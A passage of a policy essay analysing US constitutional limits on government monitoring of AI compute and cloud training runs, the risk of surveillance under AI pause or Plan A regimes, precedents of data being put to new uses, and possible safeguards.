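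The majority's reasoning covers more than location, because the majority compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that the same reasoning might one day cover a person's Amazon purchases. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that *Miller* is still good law but applies to less and less. Some courts still tend to read privacy protection more narrowly. William Fallon, a lawyer, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court found no general expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

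Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, reduce the new approach to two questions: how sensitive the data is, and whether the customer shared it for the company to use or only to store or process. A bank has to read a cheque to pay it, whereas a cloud company can run a customer's training job without looking at the data.

### What providers know and what they would have to find out

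Lisa Lu wrote her article before *Chatrie*, but her conclusions fit it well. She compares usage logs and payment details to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the Supreme Court left unprotected in 1979. Encrypted data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, and a customer who uses it has deliberately prevented even the provider from seeing the data.

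Requiring providers to search would also create a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment restrains private companies only when they act for the government. American law requires online services to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, but it does not require them to look. Several appeals courts have therefore treated companies that scan for such images as acting on their own behalf. Lu thinks courts would probably treat cloud companies the same way if a law made them report training runs they already knew about. Cloud companies don't appear to inspect customers' models now, and if the law made them do so, a court could decide that they were searching on the government's behalf.

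Providers might also find it hard to argue that customers had agreed to a search. Courts disagree about whether customers give up Fourth Amendment rights by accepting a company's terms of service. The big cloud companies' terms say that customers control their own data, and none of them say the company will monitor that data for the police.

Lu's other argument concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence people. Under a test from 1985, the government can require a business to disclose commercial information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. The number of chip-hours in a training run easily passes this test. Requiring a provider to report whether a model could help hackers is harder to justify, because the answer is a prediction and the provider may be unable to see the model at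 all. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal called for reports on models with such abilities but did not explain how those abilities would be judged.

Banks have made similar judgements in suspicious activity reports for decades, which somewhat weakens Lu's argument. But a 2024 appeals court ruling supports her. It blocked part of a California law that made social media platforms report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report on capabilities could also be challenged, but it is hard to say who would win.

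Lu also argues that the government can't force a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption. She says that code can express ideas, and that writing a back door would make the company contradict its public promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question. This argument has weaker legal support. The judges in the best-known case on encryption code as speech later withdrew their opinion, and courts often distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. If a court accepted Lu's premise, the government would probably lose, because a back door into every customer's data goes far beyond what it needs to find a few dangerous training runs.

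### Three requests

Suppose an official asks a cloud company for three things about the same customer.

| Request | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours used | Weak protection: the company's own billing record | A plain fact the company already has | Lawful |
| The customer's name | Weak protection: the customer gave it to open the account | A plain fact the company already has | Lawful |
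| The training data | Strong protection: the customer's own files, especially if encrypted | The company might have to build a tool to read them | A warrant in a particular case; a general duty would probably fail |

Records of chip-hours raise the fewest privacy concerns, because they reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life and most large customers are companies. Customers' names raise only slightly more. But a name combined with a usage record reveals more about a small clinic or a political campaign than about OpenAI, so privacy is another reason to set a high threshold for monitoring.

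*Chatrie* makes the answer on training data more certain than it was when Lu wrote. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* says that businesses as well as individuals now have better grounds to contest broad government demands for data.

The cloud provider also has rights. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because the hotels could not first challenge the demand in front of a neutral judge. A law that let officials take a provider's logs at any moment could fail for the same reason. Scheduled reports would be legally safer, and so would a subpoena that the provider can contest.

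These limits mostly restrict checks on what the chips compute. The government can still collect everything in the second and third levels of monitoring described earlier, which cover reports on large runs and customers' identities. Lu concedes that the information easiest to collect lawfully is not the most useful for detecting danger.

US constitutional limits also protect Americans more than foreigners. The customers at issue in the November 2026 chip rule are Chinese companies that use data centres abroad, and the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect a foreigner's property in another country. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional.

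### Would the government choose the mildest design?

A monitoring system could satisfy every American court and still give the government too much power. An early statement of this worry is a 2023 comment on the forum LessWrong, *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State*, whose title is a claim the commenter disputes. The post under discussion had cited a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking training runs without exposing private data. The commenter pointed out that Shavit called it a set of open problems, not a finished solution. The commenter also asked why, even if the design worked, anyone should expect a government to install only the minimum hardware needed to measure a training run.

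Some past monitoring systems stayed narrow, while others expanded. Inspectors of chemical plants accept instruments that recognise only relevant chemicals, and the last START treaty let each side cover its warheads. In both cases, the people facing inspection helped to write the rules. Bank customers did not, and banks' duties to monitor them grew for fifty years. AI developers and cloud companies are rich enough to bargain for a narrow design, but their users will probably be protected only if the companies' interests match theirs.

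The commenter's larger fear was that AI systems would do most of the important thinking, while governments decided which systems above a certain level of ability could exist. Defenders of compute rules usually reply that few firms are affected, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that nobody would take away anyone's current laptop or phone. These are good answers to the fear of mass surveillance, as long as the threshold stays high and nobody reads users' text, but they don't address the fear of governments controlling AI. If everyone depends on models from five companies, a government can influence them all by giving orders to those companies.

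The blogger thedavidsj argues that a government can control uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity from a nuclear plant, whereas AI chips are themselves the general-purpose technology. The blogger, who has advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses of chips while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Later designs, such as rerunning a sample of jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, are more promising, but nobody has shown that they work at full scale.

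The same essay accepts some export controls and know-your-customer rules. It objects to control of the world's whole supply of compute, especially while democracies are weakening. This distinction seems right, because a government can use customer checks to learn who is renting chips without gaining the power to decide who may have any, which control of the whole supply would give it.

### From a pause to a police state

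Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) is about bans, not reporting. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. They might do so openly, through rules so strict that they amount to a ban, or by extending a pause that was meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett expects the same of a pause on AI because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, so the condition for ending the pause might never be met.

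Enforcement would also have to cover cheaper training runs every year. Barnett cites an estimate of the human brain's computing power which suggests that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. He estimated that this much computing cost around $1 million in 2023. If the price halves every two and a half years, as in the historical trend he cites, the same run would cost about $60,000 in 2033. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, so on Barnett's figures, the treaty might eventually allow human-level AI even if it were perfectly enforced.

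Better algorithms would make a ban even harder to enforce, because they come from small experiments and published papers. Barnett writes that to stop them, governments would need to monitor researchers and suppress what most people regard as free speech. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, much as tax havens profit by undercutting other countries' taxes. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. He calls this uncertain and does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He would even accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he does not think the evidence shows that.

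Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, thought governments would probably fail to agree on a global one. If they did agree, she argued, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe in itself.

Barnett and Belrose's argument is persuasive about a ban that lasts for generations. It is much weaker against a duty to report the largest training runs, because officials can raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper and exempt the older, smaller runs. Plan A falls between the two. It avoids an outright ban by letting the permitted level of ability rise, but it also includes a possible cap on consumer hardware, the kind of extension Barnett predicts.

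### The argument over Plan A

In July 2026, Séb Krier complained that Plan A's checks catch cheating but do not prevent abuse. He wrote that people worried about powerful AI companies tend to forget that states committed more of the great horrors of the past than businesses did. Taps on data-centre networks and the power to shut down most training would give a government tools for repression. He found the plan's appendix on abuse unpersuasive.

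*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that the government can already see inside data centres, commandeer companies, and destroy a company's income by blocking its exports. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 supports the last point.

The claim about seeing inside data centres is weaker. After *Chatrie*, the government would probably need a warrant to read customers' files. One commenter also objected that a government uses up political capital when it exercises such powers today. A permanent tap would also bypass the company, which can otherwise resist a request, as Google did in the Virginia robbery case. According to WilmerHale, the police first wanted more data on all 19 phones near the credit union, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted. The reply therefore shows that governments already have some power over AI, but not that Plan A would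 add none. A member of the Plan A team conceded in the discussion that the plan involves governments more than the present system does, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

The team's second reply is that transparency spreads power. Under Plan A, the public and foreign governments would see much of what only the US government can demand today, including the code used to train leading models. If regulators banned a training method, anyone could examine the evidence. This is a better answer, because secrecy made the June episode hard to challenge, and a government that had to publish its reasons would find it harder to punish a company for its politics.

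But transparency restrains a government only if people can act on what they learn. American voters and judges can, but Krier doubted that the Chinese public could, and the response does not explain how they would. Much of the training data would also stay in a closed database that only AI systems could fully audit. The team member said that full transparency is not essential to Plan A and that weaker versions would be compatible with it. A weak version would keep the taps but lose much of the protection against abuse.

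### How old records found new uses

Krier's fear would matter less if governments normally kept such powers to their original purpose. They often haven't.

In February 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers against protesters whose trucks were blocking central Ottawa. It extended money-laundering rules to crowdfunding sites and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without a court order. Banks already had to know who their customers were, so they were able to freeze more than 200 accounts within days. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably and violated the protesters' rights, but by then the accounts had been open again for almost two years.

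Drug records have had a similar history. States built their prescription databases largely to help doctors and pharmacists notice patients who were collecting pills from several sources. New Hampshire's law let the police see a patient's record only with a court order based on probable cause. The DEA sent a subpoena instead, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ordered the state to comply despite its own law.

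The Internal Revenue Service obtained data on over 14,000 customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. One of them sued. The Sentinel (2026), citing a brief in the case, reports that a federal appeals court rejected his claim because it saw the data as equivalent to the bank records in *Miller*. FinCEN's proposal on the immigration status of company owners could become another such case.

These cases show how expansion happens, but not how often, because they are all examples of it. Officials with a new problem found that a company or another agency already had useful records, and using them was cheaper than collecting new ones. A list of who rents AI chips would interest tax inspectors, and perhaps police looking for the operator of a banned model.

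The SWIFT agreement and FinCEN's abandoned ownership register show that expansion is not inevitable. In the SWIFT case, the European Parliament could refuse, a protection that neither the Canadian protesters nor the New Hampshire patients had at the time.

### Safeguards

The proposals and precedents offer these protections:

| Safeguard | Proposal or model | What it would prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
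| Collect only measured facts, such as chip-hours | Lu | Officials reading customers' data; companies having to guess what a model can do |
| Use devices that reveal only whether a customer complied | Lu; Bernabei and colleagues | Leaks of data and trade secrets |
| Cover only the largest customers, and update the threshold | Lu; Egan and Heim | Gradual extension to universities, small firms and individuals |
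| Leave names with the providers until officials have a reason to ask | The division between federal and state drug records | One database of everyone who rents chips |
| Require a judge's approval at each step towards more private data | Justice Jackson's opinion in *Chatrie* | Officials widening a search on their own authority |
| Forbid other uses, and let outside overseers block searches | The SWIFT agreement | Use for tax, immigration or politics |
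| Publish decisions and the evidence for them | Plan A | Secret or arbitrary bans on particular models |
| Make the power expire unless legislators renew it | The chemical-plant security law | A temporary power becoming permanent by default |

Not all of these safeguards would survive a government determined to break them. A later legislature can change a law that bans other uses of the data. The New Hampshire case also shows that one part of a government may not respect another's promise. Not collecting the data is more reliable, since a future government can't misuse records that don't exist.

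Encryption and narrow reports would not limit the use of a switch that can stop data centres, because the switch needs no customer data to work. The only protections would be rules about who may press it and a quick way to challenge a shutdown. The Canadian protesters waited almost two years for a ruling, and an AI company cut off from its chips for that long would probably lose its customers.
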